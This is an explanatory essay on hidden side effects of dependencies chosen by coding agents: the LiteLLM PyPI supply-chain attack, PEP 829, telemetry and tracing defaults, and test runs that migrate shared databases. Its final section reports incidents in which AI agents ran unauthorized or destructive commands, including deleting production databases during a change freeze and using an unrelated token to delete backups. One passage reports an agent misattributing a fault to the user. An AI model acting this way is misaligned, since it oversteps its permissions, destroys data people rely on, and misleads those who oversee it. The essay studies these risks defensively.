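On 24 March 2026, an attacker used a `.pth` file to run malicious code through LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use language models from many providers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists two malicious versions on PyPI. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in one module of LiteLLM's gateway server and could run only if a program loaded that module. Version 1.82.8 also had a `.pth` file, which ran malicious code whenever Python started with LiteLLM installed, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

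FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains how the company, which uses LiteLLM in its own product, discovered the attack. The malicious version reached one of its machines as a transitive dependency of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) plugin running inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. MCP is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools.

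The machine then crashed because the `.pth` file had started a second Python process to do its work. Like any Python process, this one ran the `.pth` file at startup, which launched another process, and the number of processes grew exponentially until the machine failed. FutureSearch calls this a bug in the malware. One of the company's engineers, who might otherwise have had no reason to investigate, noticed the problem and used Claude Code to help find the cause.

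The malicious code searched the machine for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. If the machine had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that run containers, the code also read the cluster's stored secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every computer in it.

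According to LiteLLM, the malicious versions were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes, until PyPI quarantined them. FutureSearch, which says version 1.82.8 was published at 10:52, reported it to PyPI and LiteLLM's maintainers. The owner's account closed a public GitHub report as "not planned", and hundreds of bots spammed the discussion. FutureSearch inferred from this that the attacker probably controlled the account.

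LiteLLM suspects that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believes they used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM's packages. They appear to have uploaded the two versions directly to PyPI. FutureSearch found no matching release of 1.82.8 on GitHub, so even a careful review of LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the attack.

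The people at risk had installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, or had installed something else that depended on it, such as an agent framework or MCP server. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it specifies exact versions of its dependencies. LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant, checked earlier releases, and published a clean version on 30 March.

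Both companies suggested running `pip show litellm` to find the installed version. But pip is a Python program, so on a machine with version 1.82.8, this check would normally have run the `.pth` file again. LiteLLM also recommended searching the package folder for the file by name, which is safer because it doesn't start Python.

The side effect in the Cursor incident was better hidden than the update check in `salesplot`. A reviewer suspicious of `salesplot` could start from the import line and read the package's initializer. In the Cursor incident, the code ran without an import line, and the package was installed only because a plugin depended on it.

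### PEP 829 and its limits

One week after the attack, the Python developer Barry Warsaw proposed PEP 829, which cites recent attacks through `.pth` files as a reason for the change. The August release notes from Python (2026) list it among the main new features of Python 3.15.

PEP 829 introduced the new kind of startup file mentioned earlier, which names a function to run. Its name ends in `.start`, and for `salesplot` it might contain a single line:

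```
salesplot.setup:register
```

When Python starts, it imports the module named before the colon and calls the function named after it. Anyone who inspects the package can tell from the list of files that it has startup code, and can then look up the function. They would also need to read the rest of the module's top-level code and the package's initializer, because both run when Python imports `salesplot.setup` to find the function.

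According to the Python documentation, Python 3.15 still executes `import` lines in `.pth` files unless there is a `.start` file with the same base name, and it reports that the lines are outdated only if the user has asked for detailed output. After a three-year transition, Python 3.18 will ignore these lines, and Python 3.20 will begin to warn about them. If Python keeps releasing one version a year, 3.18 is due in 2029. Warsaw wanted the two years without warnings because many packages will support both old and new versions of Python, and their users couldn't do anything about a warning. In the meantime, a file like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8 would still run on an up-to-date installation of Python 3.15.

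When the Python Steering Council accepted the proposal, it noted that the change "narrows one specific vector", attacks that put code directly into a `.pth` file. This may do little to hinder attackers, who can put malicious code in an ordinary module instead, as in LiteLLM 1.82.7, which had no `.pth` file. An attacker who wants code to run at every start can use a `.start` file. Python also still tries to import the optional modules `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize` whenever it starts.

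In the debate before the Python Steering Council's decision, one participant objected that making startup code easier to inspect doesn't improve security, because installing a package is no safer than before. This seems right for a user who installs a package without inspecting it, but less so for a company that scans packages before its agents can use them, since a scanner can flag every `.start` file without interpreting any code. PEP 829 leaves room for a future policy that would permit or block startup code by package, much as npm's allowlist does for install scripts, but it doesn't define one.

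### Lazy imports

Lazy imports in Python 3.15 are mainly meant to make programs start faster. In Pittala's measurements on a Mac, the median package took 12.3 milliseconds to import, and the slowest, LiteLLM, took 870.

If the agent writes `lazy import salesplot`, Python creates only a placeholder and loads the package when the program first uses the name. In the sales script, that happens on the second line, `data = salesplot.read("sales.csv")`, so the update request goes out there instead of on the first line. If the server is down, the error also appears on the second line, although according to the Python documentation, the message includes the location of the original import. A program that draws a chart only when the user asks for one might never send the request.

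Lazy imports can prevent some unnecessary side effects, but they make it harder to tell from the code when the rest will happen. They also don't affect startup files.

The `lazy` keyword applies to one import at a time. Real Python explains that the Steering Council rejected an earlier proposal to make all imports lazy with a single switch, in part because library authors would have had to test their code with and without lazy imports. Python 3.15 does include such a switch, but it is off by default, and the person who runs the program decides whether to use it. A good reason to try it is Pittala's estimate that it cuts the import overhead of typical use by more than half.

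Two studies have tested what happens when nearly all imports are lazy. Alexopoulos, Karakatsanis and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Cold-Start Latency in Serverless Applications via Dynamic Slicing*, made every eligible import lazy in serverless applications (programs that a cloud provider starts on demand) and their dependencies, using a release candidate of Python 3.15. Of the 29 applications they could build, 15 failed before returning a result. Pittala tested individual packages on Python 3.15.2, and 12 of the 461 that normally import without error failed at the lazy import itself.

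The 52% and 2.6% rates are less contradictory than they look, because an application uses many packages and one incompatible package can be enough to break it. If each package had an independent 2.6% chance of failing, an application with 28 packages would fail about half the time.

Pittala's figure also counts only failures at the import statement, and a lazy import statement does very little. When Pittala also read each package's names, or repeated the imports that other packages make from it, failures rose to 38, or 8.2%. At that rate, an application with nine packages would fail about half the time. These calculations are rough because failures aren't independent. For example, the mathematics package sympy failed because its dependency mpmath failed. Even 38 is a lower bound, since Pittala never called the packages' functions, whereas the applications had to process an input and return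 a result.

The choice of software probably matters too. Many of the applications do machine learning or data analysis, and Pittala's 38 failures include torch and pandas, two popular libraries for that work. The difference in Python versions could affect the comparison in either direction. Between a late release candidate and 3.15.2, one package in Pittala's test began to work and three others stopped working.

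All 15 application failures happened because a module's import-time code ran later than the program required. Alexopoulos and colleagues give a small example in which a main program imports a module called `plugins` and never uses that name again. When Python loads `plugins`, its top-level code adds a function to a shared list, and the main program later looks that function up. With a lazy import, Python doesn't load `plugins` until the program uses the name. The program never does, so the function isn't added to the list and the lookup fails.

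Effects like this one stay inside the program, as do most of those that Pittala describes. The failure rates therefore show that many packages rely on import-time side effects, but not how many contact a server or write a file. Effects inside the program still matter to a coding agent, because `import plugins` looks like an unused import. An agent tidying a file could easily delete it, and the program would then fail at a line the agent hadn't touched.

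## Telemetry and tracing that libraries send by default

The update check in `salesplot` contacted the vendor but sent no sales data. Real libraries also send data to their makers, usually while a program is using them. Some send little more than a version number, and others send the full text of every exchange with a language model.

### Usage counts, crash reports, traces and download statistics

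Software makers collect usage counts to learn which features people use. GitHub (2026) began collecting them in version 2.91.0 of GitHub CLI, its command-line tool. If few people use a new subcommand, GitHub plans to reconsider the subcommand's design or make it easier to find. A library typically sends a count when a program creates one of its objects or calls one of its functions. The message often includes a random identifier, which lets the maker distinguish a thousand users from one user with a thousand runs. The message may go to an analytics service such as PostHog or Google Analytics.

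According to Sonar's *Telemetry and privacy*, when the SonarQube command-line tool crashes, it sends a report to Sentry, a service that collects errors for software makers. The report contains the type of error, its message, the list of function calls that led to it, the tool's version and the operating system. The tool removes the path of the user's home directory before sending the report. The message is the risky part because programmers can put anything in it, including the record that the program was processing. CrewAI's *Telemetry* explains that the CrewAI library reports only the name of the error type, such as `TimeoutError`, because a message can contain prompts, file paths or credentials.

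A trace records what a program does, step by step. In a program built around a language model, it can include every prompt, every response, and the arguments and results of every tool (a function that the model can call). Traces usually contain far more than counts or crash reports, but they are also more useful to the developers who send them, who read them to find out why their own program went wrong.

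Registries can collect download statistics without any code in the package. When pip or npm fetches a package, the registry receives the package's name and version, the time, and the machine's IP address. Pip also sends details such as the Python version and operating system. Turning off a library's telemetry doesn't stop this, because the download comes first. For package authors who want more data than the registry provides, the analytics company Scarf offers an npm package whose install script reports installations to the company. npm 12 skips that script unless the project's developers approve it.

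### Five libraries and their defaults

The OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI, Chroma, Graphiti and the Ultralytics Python package all send data unless someone turns this off. The first two are frameworks for building programs in which language models use tools. Chroma is a database that finds texts with similar meanings, Graphiti stores an agent's memory as a network of facts, and the Ultralytics package detects objects in images. Chroma's *Telemetry* lists the data that Chroma sends, and Zep's *Telemetry* does the same for Graphiti.

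| Library and date of documentation | Default | Trigger | What leaves the machine | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, April 2026 | On | Each agent run | Inputs and outputs of models and tools | `OPENAI_AGENTS_DISABLE_TRACING=1` |
| CrewAI, December 2026 | On, but task text only with `share_crew` | Runs, tasks, tool use, commands | Versions, settings, names of agent roles, tools and models, success or failure | `CREWAI_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=true` |
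| Chroma, September 2025 | On | Adding, changing, reading or deleting items | Versions, environment, collection ID, number of items | `ANONYMIZED_TELEMETRY=False` |
| Graphiti (Zep), November 2026 | On, except when it detects a test run | Creating a `Graphiti` object | Random ID, version, processor type, names of providers | `GRAPHITI_TELEMETRY_ENABLED=false` |
| Ultralytics usage data, November 2026 | On | Use of the package | Features used, typical command options, system and performance data | `sync=False` |
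| Ultralytics crash reports, November 2026 | On if `sentry-sdk` is present | Crash in a `yolo` command | Error message, function calls, machine name, package versions | `sync=False` |

Graphiti sends the least, but creating one object still stores a random ID in a file under the user's home directory and sends a message to PostHog. The message contains no credentials, file paths, search queries or stored facts.

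CrewAI's default telemetry leaves out prompts and task descriptions but includes some text the developer wrote, such as an agent's role. A developer who gives an agent the role "Northwind takeover analyst" therefore discloses a possible takeover to CrewAI. The company warns users not to put personal information in the names of roles and tools, and the same advice would make sense for business secrets. The telemetry also includes which AI coding assistant, if any, is running the process, which CrewAI infers from the names of environment variables. The documented list of data sent by default grew from 13 entries in September 2026 to 15 in December, so a user who accepted the September list had not seen the full December list.

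Ultralytics sends crash reports only if the project already has `sentry-sdk`, Sentry's Python library, which Ultralytics does not install itself. An agent could easily add it for another reason. Amplifying's *Sentry*, part of a study of which tools Claude Code recommends, reports that older Claude models chose Sentry in 101 of 160 answers. One of the prompts was just "add error monitoring to this app". If an agent followed such a request by adding `sentry-sdk` to a Python project that also runs `yolo` commands, Ultralytics would start getting crash reports from those commands, even though neither the request nor the agent's new code mentioned Ultralytics.

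### Tracing in the OpenAI Agents SDK

Suppose an agent writes this program for a shop, using the SDK:

```
from agents import Agent, Runner, function_tool

@function_tool
def find_order(number: str) -> str:
    return open(f"orders/{number}.txt").read()

helper = Agent(name="Order helper", tools=[find_order])
result = Runner.run_sync(helper, "Where is order 1042?")
print(result.final_output)
```

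The code shows that the program sends the question to a model and lets the model look up an order, but nothing in it mentions tracing. According to OpenAI's *Configuring the SDK*, the first line already makes the SDK look for the environment variable `OPENAI_API_KEY`, which it uses both to call models and to upload traces.

OpenAI's *Tracing* describes what the SDK records and when it uploads the data. `Runner.run_sync` starts a trace, and the SDK records a "span", a step with a start and an end time, for each model response and function call. For this program, the spans would contain the question, the text of the order file and the answer. The SDK uploads spans to OpenAI in the background every few seconds, or sooner if many have accumulated. It also uploads them when the program exits, so even a program that runs for one second normally sends its trace.

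If the program uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI learns little from the trace, because the model already needs the question and the order to answer. The trace is a second copy, which the developer can inspect on a dashboard. Anyone else with access to that dashboard can also read it, including people who may not have had access to the shop's order files.

The default matters more when the program uses another company's model or one running on the shop's own computer. The SDK can trace those too, which OpenAI offers as a free feature. Suppose the developer chose a local model to keep orders in-house, but the machine has an `OPENAI_API_KEY` left over from another project. With the default settings, the SDK would use that key to upload the orders to OpenAI. This is the ambient authority problem again, because nobody gave the SDK the key for that purpose.

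Organizations whose agreements with OpenAI rule out data retention can't use tracing. Everyone else can turn it off with an environment variable, in code for the whole program, or for a single run. A separate setting keeps the trace but omits inputs and outputs. OpenAI's guide, *Integrations and observability*, recommends reducing tracing rather than removing all means of observing a program, which is reasonable if the developer knows that tracing is on.

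The default appears stable. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* lists no change to it up to version 0.13.0. The company's newer Agents API also traces new sessions by default and records inputs and outputs, according to its *Tracing* page.

### Prompts and responses in Task Master

Task Master, also known as claude-task-master, divides a software project into tasks for coding agents. Its December 2025 release notes, *task-master-ai@0.37.0*, announce that the tool now records prompts and responses for all its AI operations and sends them to Sentry. The entry appears under "Patch Changes", a heading normally used for small fixes. Unlike the traces from OpenAI's SDK, these records go to Task Master's account, so users lose privacy without getting a dashboard.

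Users can opt out by turning off a configuration option called `anonymousTelemetry`, which is on by default. The data may not be anonymous, because it includes prompts, and a prompt about a software project can easily name a customer or an unreleased product. Task Master's source code also turns on a Sentry option that permits the collection of personal information. A filter on Sentry's servers removes card numbers and passwords from most data, but Sentry's *Data Privacy* lists AI prompts among the fields that the filter did not cover by default in 2025.

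Task Master's startup function prints a confirmation if the user has opted out of telemetry, but normally prints nothing when telemetry is on. If an error prevents the function from reading the user's preference, it leaves telemetry on. According to a code comment, this ensures telemetry works during initialization. The opt-out applies only to people who store their tasks locally, not to those who use the company's online service. The *task-master-ai* changelog shows no reversal of the default up to version 0.43.1.

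An upgrade can also make a library send more data than before. Many developers use Sentry's library to collect errors from their own applications in their own Sentry accounts. Sentry's *From one switch to a control panel* explains that version 10 of the JavaScript library left out AI inputs and outputs unless a developer asked for them, but version 11 includes them by default, along with web request bodies, cookies and data from database queries. The line that starts the library, `Sentry.init({})`, can stay the same. Sentry clearly warned its users about the new defaults and published the settings that restore the old behavior. But an agent asked to "update the dependencies" can make the change by editing one version number, and a reviewer who sees that edit in the manifest has no particular reason to suspect that the application may start sending customers' messages to Sentry.

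### How an opt-out can fail

An opt-out may fail because of a small mistake in its value. CrewAI's `CREWAI_DISABLE_TELEMETRY` variable accepts `true`, `1`, `yes` and `on`, in upper or lower case. According to CrewAI, the library ignores any other value, such as `disabled`, and leaves telemetry on. A second variable, `OTEL_SDK_DISABLED`, is meant to turn off OpenTelemetry, a widely used system for collecting traces, throughout the program. Setting it to `1` stops CrewAI's telemetry but not that of other libraries, because OpenTelemetry itself accepts only `true`.

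An agent can also leave data collection on by copying the official example. Ultralytics puts two commands in one short block of code. The first, `settings.update({"sync": False})`, turns data collection off. The second, `settings.reset()`, restores the defaults, which turn it on again. Readers are supposed to choose one, but an agent that copied and ran the whole block would end up with data collection on, even though the code would still have a comment saying that it disables analytics.

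Other failures come from settings that do less than their names suggest. In OpenAI's SDK, `add_trace_processor` sends traces to another service but also keeps sending them to OpenAI. A developer who wants to stop the uploads to OpenAI needs `set_trace_processors`, which replaces the default. Traces sent elsewhere can still contain prompts and responses. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, an add-on for sending the SDK's traces to other monitoring tools, includes both unless the user turns that off.

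OpenAI's SDK has a setting that should keep inputs and outputs out of its traces. In August 2025 a developer, panilya, reported in *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools* that when one agent used another as a tool, the trace still showed the second agent's instructions, input and output. This is one user's report about an old version, so it is weak evidence about the SDK today.

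In *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports turning off tracing, which stopped the traces, and setting two variables that keep model and tool data out of logs. The data still appeared under "Logs" on OpenAI's website, probably because these are different logs. The variables control messages that the SDK writes on the user's machine, while the website shows requests that OpenAI's servers have received.

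It can be hard to check whether a telemetry opt-out worked. Graphiti turns telemetry off when it detects pytest, a popular Python testing tool, probably because test runs would distort the statistics. A team could therefore record all network traffic during its tests, find no message to PostHog, and then deploy a program that sends one whenever it creates a `Graphiti` object. Coding agents are especially likely to miss this because they mostly check their work by running tests. Graphiti also ignores telemetry errors, so if a firewall blocks the message, the program runs normally and gives no sign that it tried to send one.

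CrewAI's telemetry doesn't appear in the user's own monitoring tools, because the library sends it through a separate internal channel. This separation helps protect privacy, because it also prevents CrewAI from receiving traces of the user's web server or database. But a developer who looks for outgoing telemetry in those tools won't find CrewAI's. A more reliable check is to run the program as it will run in production and monitor its network traffic from outside the process.

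A shared opt-out setting would prevent some of these mistakes. Several tools recognize the variable `DO_NOT_TRACK=1`, and dbt Labs' *dbt Wizard CLI data use and telemetry* lists it as the first opt-out its program checks. None of the five libraries in the table lists it as an opt-out. To stop all five from sending telemetry or traces, a user has to know that the agent installed them and know a different setting for each.

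### The dispute over defaults

Maintainers have a good reason to want data from ordinary users. XcodeBuildMCP, a tool that lets agents build Apple applications, depends on other software that can fail in unusual ways. Its maintainers argue that many faults appear only on users' machines, and that default error reports let the team fix them without asking every user to file a bug. Usage counts also help maintainers decide which features to keep.

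Maintainers usually argue for collecting such data by default because few people would turn it on themselves. That seems right, since reporting to a vendor brings the individual user almost no immediate benefit. Volunteers may also differ from other users, for instance by being more experienced, so a small opt-in sample could mislead the maintainers. The developers of Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, removed telemetry provided by Scarf but still wanted to know how people used their software. A draft proposal from 2026 would bring back a more limited form with an easy opt-out, and sets a target of more than 20% participation. It also lists "trust rebuilding" among its goals, which suggests that the earlier telemetry damaged trust.

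The main objection is that users have to rely on the maker's description, which may be wrong even if nobody meant to deceive them. XcodeBuildMCP's *Investigation*, the project's own audit in February 2026 after a complaint, found that its telemetry was broader than its privacy page had stated. The tool sent all logged errors to Sentry, including failures in users' own projects, and attached details such as the user name and home directory. The team then limited collection to failures inside the tool. The mismatch came to light because the source code was public and someone read it.

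Another objection to traces is that their contents often belong to someone other than the developer. In the shop example, the order file might contain a customer's name and address. The developer can decide whether to share statistics about the program, but it is much less clear that this decision should cover the customer's address.

It is therefore reasonable for libraries to collect counts and carefully limited crash reports by default, but the case for sending prompts and responses to a maintainer is weak. CrewAI's approach to errors shows that a maintainer can learn how often something fails, and roughly why, without collecting the text that caused the failure. Full traces are easier to defend when they go to the developer's own account, since the developer benefits from them, but that isn't a reason to start tracing before anyone asks for it.

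### Go's local counters

The Go programming language's tools count events, such as the use of a feature, but by default they keep the counts on the user's computer. Users can run `go telemetry on` to share the counts, or `go telemetry off` to stop even the local counting.

After a user opts in, the Go tools may upload a report once a week. Go's *Privacy Policy* limits these reports to counters approved in advance. The user's computer keeps a copy of each report, so the user can see exactly what was sent. Google publishes the reports it receives in a public dataset, so people outside the company can use the same information as the Go team.

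Go's design also handles errors more cautiously than Task Master's. According to Go's *package telemetry*, a Go tool that can't read the user's preference keeps counting locally but uploads nothing. A damaged settings file could therefore prevent the Go team from receiving a report that a user had agreed to send, whereas the corresponding error in Task Master can cause it to send a user's prompts even though they had refused.

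Go's approach has limits as a model for libraries. It covers only tools that the Go team maintains, so a third-party Go package can still contact its vendor. Counters can't replace a trace when a developer needs to know what a model answered. The Go team also depends on people agreeing to share data, and it asks some of them through gopls, the program that provides Go support in code editors. A person who leaves the editing to an agent is less likely to see that request, so the public dataset may increasingly underrepresent code that agents write.

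### Who sees the notice when an agent chooses the library

A developer who chooses a library themselves usually visits its website and might notice a page about telemetry. When an agent chooses the library, the user may not even know its name. The agent may have read the maker's telemetry notice or seen it in training, but that doesn't inform the user whose data is being sent.

Notices in the terminal have the same problem. Mezmo's *Telemetry & Privacy* describes a careful design for Aura, a command-line tool that sends no telemetry until it has shown the user a one-time notice and the user has sent a first message. However, a program can't verify that a person read the notice. If an agent runs Aura, the notice may be among hundreds of lines of output that the harness collapses or the agent summarizes.

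Asking users about telemetry is better than displaying a notice, but it works only if someone can answer. The installer of Claude-mem, an add-on that gives coding agents a longer memory, asks once at the end of installation so that "the default is never silent". It skips the question in automated and non-interactive installations, which is how agents often install software, because the installation would otherwise wait indefinitely for an answer.

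It is hard to call this meaningful consent. The user asked the agent to build something and could reasonably expect it to use libraries. That may cover the version number and processor type that Graphiti sends, which few people would object to sharing. It doesn't cover the contents of a customer's order, and the customer has even less chance than the user to see a notice.

The agent is in the best position to tell the user what a library sends by default, because it knows which library it chose and can read the documentation in seconds. It could ask before using a library that sends prompts or responses, and mention smaller defaults in its closing report. It could also write the choice into the project's code or configuration. In the shop example, a call to `set_tracing_disabled(True)` would stop the uploads and show a reviewer that the SDK has a tracing feature. If the user wants tracing,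 a line that explicitly leaves it on would make the uploads visible too. Setting an environment variable only in the agent's own shell isn't enough, because the variable disappears when the session ends and the deployed program starts with tracing on.

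## Dependencies that write to databases and other shared services

A *shared write* is a change to state that other people or programs rely on, such as the structure or rows of a team's database, or the list of results that colleagues use to compare models. Telemetry sends information to a vendor without changing the user's own systems, but a library that makes a shared write on its own can disrupt the work of people who know nothing about the agent's task.

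Some messages are hard to classify as telemetry or shared writes. An automatic error report sent to a team's own Sentry account goes to a vendor's server, but it is a shared write because it also joins the list of errors that the team's engineers work from. The usage message that Graphiti sends to its maker is only telemetry, because none of Graphiti's users work with it.

### Three conditions

A dependency can usually write to a shared service unnoticed only when three conditions hold. The library writes without an explicit call from the agent's code, for instance when the program starts or when the library detects another installed package. The process has credentials that the service accepts, often because of ambient authority, meaning that it can use whatever credentials are available in its environment. The library's default address belongs to a live service. If the process has no password,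 the write fails with a login error, and if the address is that of a database on the agent's own machine, the write succeeds but affects nobody else.

A single environment variable, such as `DATABASE_URL`, often holds a database's location, user name and password. According to the hosting company Heroku, this variable determines which database a program connects to in Rails, a web application framework, even when the program is running in test mode. Heroku wanted this because a project's configuration file might name a database on the developer's laptop, which doesn't exist on Heroku's servers. But if the variable on a laptop is set to a live database, tests run there use that database too.

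An agent's commands may also run with different environment variables from the user's. *[BUG] .env file automatically loaded into bash environment for tool calls*, platy's bug report about Claude Code 2.0.55, describes integration tests that ran against the wrong services. Claude Code had loaded the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep addresses and passwords, into the environment of every command. When platy asked about it, Claude attributed the problem to platy's own shell configuration. This is one person's report about one version, but it shows why a test command that was safe in the user's terminal may not be safe when an agent runs it.

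### Integrations that depend on what is installed

Sentry's Python library looks for other packages when a program starts it. If the program depends on the OpenAI Agents SDK, Sentry automatically turns on its integration for that SDK, according to Sentry's *OpenAI Agents for Python*. Version 3.0 of the Python library records AI inputs and outputs by default, as does version 11 of Sentry's JavaScript library.

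Suppose the shop in the previous section already uses Sentry 3.0 to trace its website, and an agent adds the order helper without touching the line that starts Sentry. The customer's order file would still end up in two extra places, OpenAI's trace dashboard and the shop's Sentry account.

Sentry turns on its integration for Flask, a web framework, when it detects the package, but developers have to add the integration themselves for asyncio, Python's system for concurrent tasks. They can block an integration by name or turn off all the automatic ones.

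Automatic detection is convenient because a developer who installs an error monitor presumably wants errors from the whole application and could easily forget one when listing frameworks by hand. But an installed package is weak evidence of what the developer wants, since it may be there only because another package needs it.

### Experiment trackers

Machine-learning teams often use an experiment tracker, a service that stores the settings and results of each training run. The `Trainer` class in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models and similar systems, can report to more than a dozen such services. In version 4 of the library, it reported by default to every supported tracker that was installed. In *SFTTrainer is using wandb.ai*, adimaunahan asked how to train a model locally without an account at Weights & Biases, a popular tracker. The answer was to add `report_to="none"`.

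Version 5 made that the default, as Hugging Face's *Callbacks* for version 5.8.1 confirms. DepScope, which collects incompatible changes in packages, notes that users now have to name the trackers they want. Hugging Face's *콜백*, the Korean translation for version 5.10.1, still describes the old rule. An agent that relies on that page, or on examples from version 4, will expect logging that no longer happens. A team that upgrades without noticing the change could have no record of new runs.

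Even when the code names a tracker, environment variables can determine where the results go. With `report_to="mlflow"`, the `Trainer` reports to MLflow, an open-source tracker, and takes the server's address from `MLFLOW_TRACKING_URI`. If `MLFLOW_RUN_ID` is also set, the `Trainer` tries to resume that run. An agent working in a terminal where a developer left that variable set could therefore add test results to an existing run. That is worse than creating an unwanted run, which a colleague can recognize and delete.

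One integration in version 5 still registers itself. When training runs as a job in Kubeflow, a system for machine learning on clusters, the `Trainer` reports progress and results to Kubeflow's server if the cluster has the relevant feature turned on. The cluster supplies the address and the token. All three conditions hold, but the people who run the cluster set this up deliberately, and the reports concern only that job.

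Whether MLflow records model calls by default depends on where the code runs. MLflow's *Tracing Databricks* tells developers to turn on automatic tracing with a call such as `mlflow.openai.autolog()`, so in an ordinary Python script the tracing is visible in the code. Microsoft's *Agent observability with MLflow Tracing* says automatic tracing is on by default in the machine learning runtime of Databricks, a cloud data platform. Databricks' *Automatic tracing and integrations* says serverless clusters are an exception and still need the call. The traces go to the active MLflow experiment, and notebooks on the platform receive their Databricks credentials automatically, according to Microsoft's *Tracing OpenAI Agents*. An agent could test a notebook on a serverless cluster, see no traces, and hand it to a colleague whose cluster records every model call.

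### Database migrations at startup

A migration is a script that changes a database's structure, for instance by adding a column. Teams keep migrations in numbered files so that every copy of the database gets the same changes in the same order. Flyway applies these migrations, and many Java teams use it with Spring Boot, a framework for building applications.

Spring Boot 3 configured the Flyway library automatically if it was present. Spring Boot 4 also needs a dedicated module, which developers normally add through `spring-boot-starter-flyway`. Spring (2025) lists "avoidance of accidental auto-configuration" among the benefits of this design. In March 2026, *Add info about new Data Initialization modules* (ppapaj, 2026) proposed a correction to the official instructions, which still didn't mention the new dependency.

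The new module makes accidental migrations less likely in a project that merely contains Flyway, but it makes little difference to one that uses Flyway on purpose. According to Spring's *Database Initialization*, Spring Boot calls `Flyway.migrate()` when the application starts and, by default, applies the migrations to the application's main database. Liquibase, an alternative to Flyway, runs by default both at startup and before tests.

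By default, Spring runs plain SQL setup scripts only on a temporary database held in the program's own memory. Flyway has no such restriction, which makes sense because teams use it to update real databases. As a result, starting the application is enough to change whichever database the configuration names.

### A test run that renames a column

The following example is hypothetical. A team runs a shop on Spring Boot 4 with Flyway. It has a shared staging database, a copy of the real system for trying out changes. A colleague has added a migration, number 8, that renames the column `phone` to `contact_phone`, but the team hasn't deployed it yet. Yesterday a developer set `SPRING_DATASOURCE_URL`, along with the matching user name and password, to the staging database to investigate a fault. Today, in the same terminal, the developer starts a coding agent and asks for a test of the discount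 rules. The agent writes this, with import lines omitted here:

```
@SpringBootTest
class DiscountTest {
    @Autowired DiscountService discounts;

    @Test
    void regularCustomersGetTenPercentOff() {
        assertEquals(90, discounts.apply(100, "regular"));
    }
}
```

Then it runs `./mvnw test`. The process inherits the developer's environment variables, which Spring Boot gives precedence over the project's configuration files, including the test file that names a local database. Spring Boot therefore connects to staging and calls Flyway, which applies migration 8 because it is missing there. The discount test passes. The version of the shop deployed on staging still queries a column called `phone`, so its customer pages stop working for everyone on the team.

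No line of the agent's code explicitly writes to the database. The closest hint is `@SpringBootTest`, which starts the whole application for the test, although the discount calculation doesn't need a database. A Java programmer who knew that the project used Flyway could infer that migrations would run, but not which ones or on which database.

If the agent had written migration 8 itself, its code would contain the new column name but still wouldn't show that running a test would apply the change to staging. A colleague reviewing the file the next day might ask for a different name without realizing that the column had already changed.

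### What happens when the agent retries

Suppose someone complains about the staging server, and the agent reruns the test to see whether the test caused the problem. Flyway records each migration it applies in a table called `flyway_schema_history`, according to DZone, and the next call to `migrate()` runs only new migrations, according to Reflectoring. The second run therefore changes nothing and logs no new migration, so an agent that looked only at this run could wrongly conclude that the tests don't change the database. The history table is better evidence, although it would show the developer's database account, not the agent.

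Retrying can also make things worse. If the agent notices a mistake in a migration it wrote, it will probably edit the file and rerun the tests. By default, Flyway stops with an error when the file for an applied migration has changed. If the agent still believes it has a private test database, it may try to fix the error by altering the history table or adding another migration, and either would write to staging again.

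Spring's documentation suggests putting test data in a migration with a very high number, such as 9999, that runs only during tests. In the example, that file would add invented customers to staging. The team's next real migration, number 9, would then fail there because, by default, Flyway won't apply a migration with a lower number than the latest one it has applied.

Other writes to shared services accumulate with each attempt. A training script that reports to an experiment tracker normally creates a new entry each time it runs, so an agent that runs the script ten times while fixing a bug can leave ten entries in the team's list of results.

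### Documented incidents

There are few documented incidents in which a coding agent wrote to a shared service through a library, and the evidence for them is poor. The closest match is a user report mentioned in one sentence on the website of cc-safe-setup, a set of safety add-ons for Claude Code. According to the report, Claude loaded a `.env` file containing the address of a production database and ran tests that wiped the database. The page promotes a tool for preventing such accidents and gives no further details.

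A better-known case from July 2026 fits only in part, because the agent typed the database command itself. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), from the security company Secure.com, retells the Reddit account of a developer who gave an agent broad access to a production database and asked it to fix problems with the structure and content. The agent ran a migration command that pointed at the live database, and within ten minutes every table was empty. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), which appears to describe the same incident, reports that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken production for a test environment and that backups restored only part of the data. A reviewer could have seen that the command would affect a database, though perhaps not which one.

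In most of the widely reported database losses, the agent issued the destructive commands itself, and no hidden side effect was involved. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent's own messages acknowledged running unauthorized commands. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that an agent at the software company PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file to delete a live database and its backups. Both cases are evidence about excessive permissions, not about libraries.

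The mechanism is well documented among human programmers. In November 2010, a configuration error made GitHub's automated tests run against its production database. GitHub's *Today's Outage* explains that the test suite deleted and re-created the database before every run, so it did the same to production. GitHub restored most tables from a backup but warned that it might have lost some recent changes.

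*How I destroyed the staging database* (Deleu, 2017) describes a case very close to the hypothetical one. Deleu had connected a local copy of an application to a shared staging database to test its speed, and had cached the settings. The project used Laravel, a PHP framework, with a testing feature that drops all tables before the tests run. The test configuration named a harmless in-memory database, but Laravel read the cached settings instead. The next test run dropped every table on staging, and restoring a snapshot took up to 20 minutes. A reviewer who checked the test configuration would have seen the in-memory database and wrongly concluded that the tests would not touch staging.

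Agent cases may be scarce because such accidents are rare, but accidents on staging databases are also easy to repair and seldom make the news. We know about Deleu's accident because he wrote a humorous post about it. A broken staging server is also hard to trace to an agent's test run if the agent's code doesn't mention a database.

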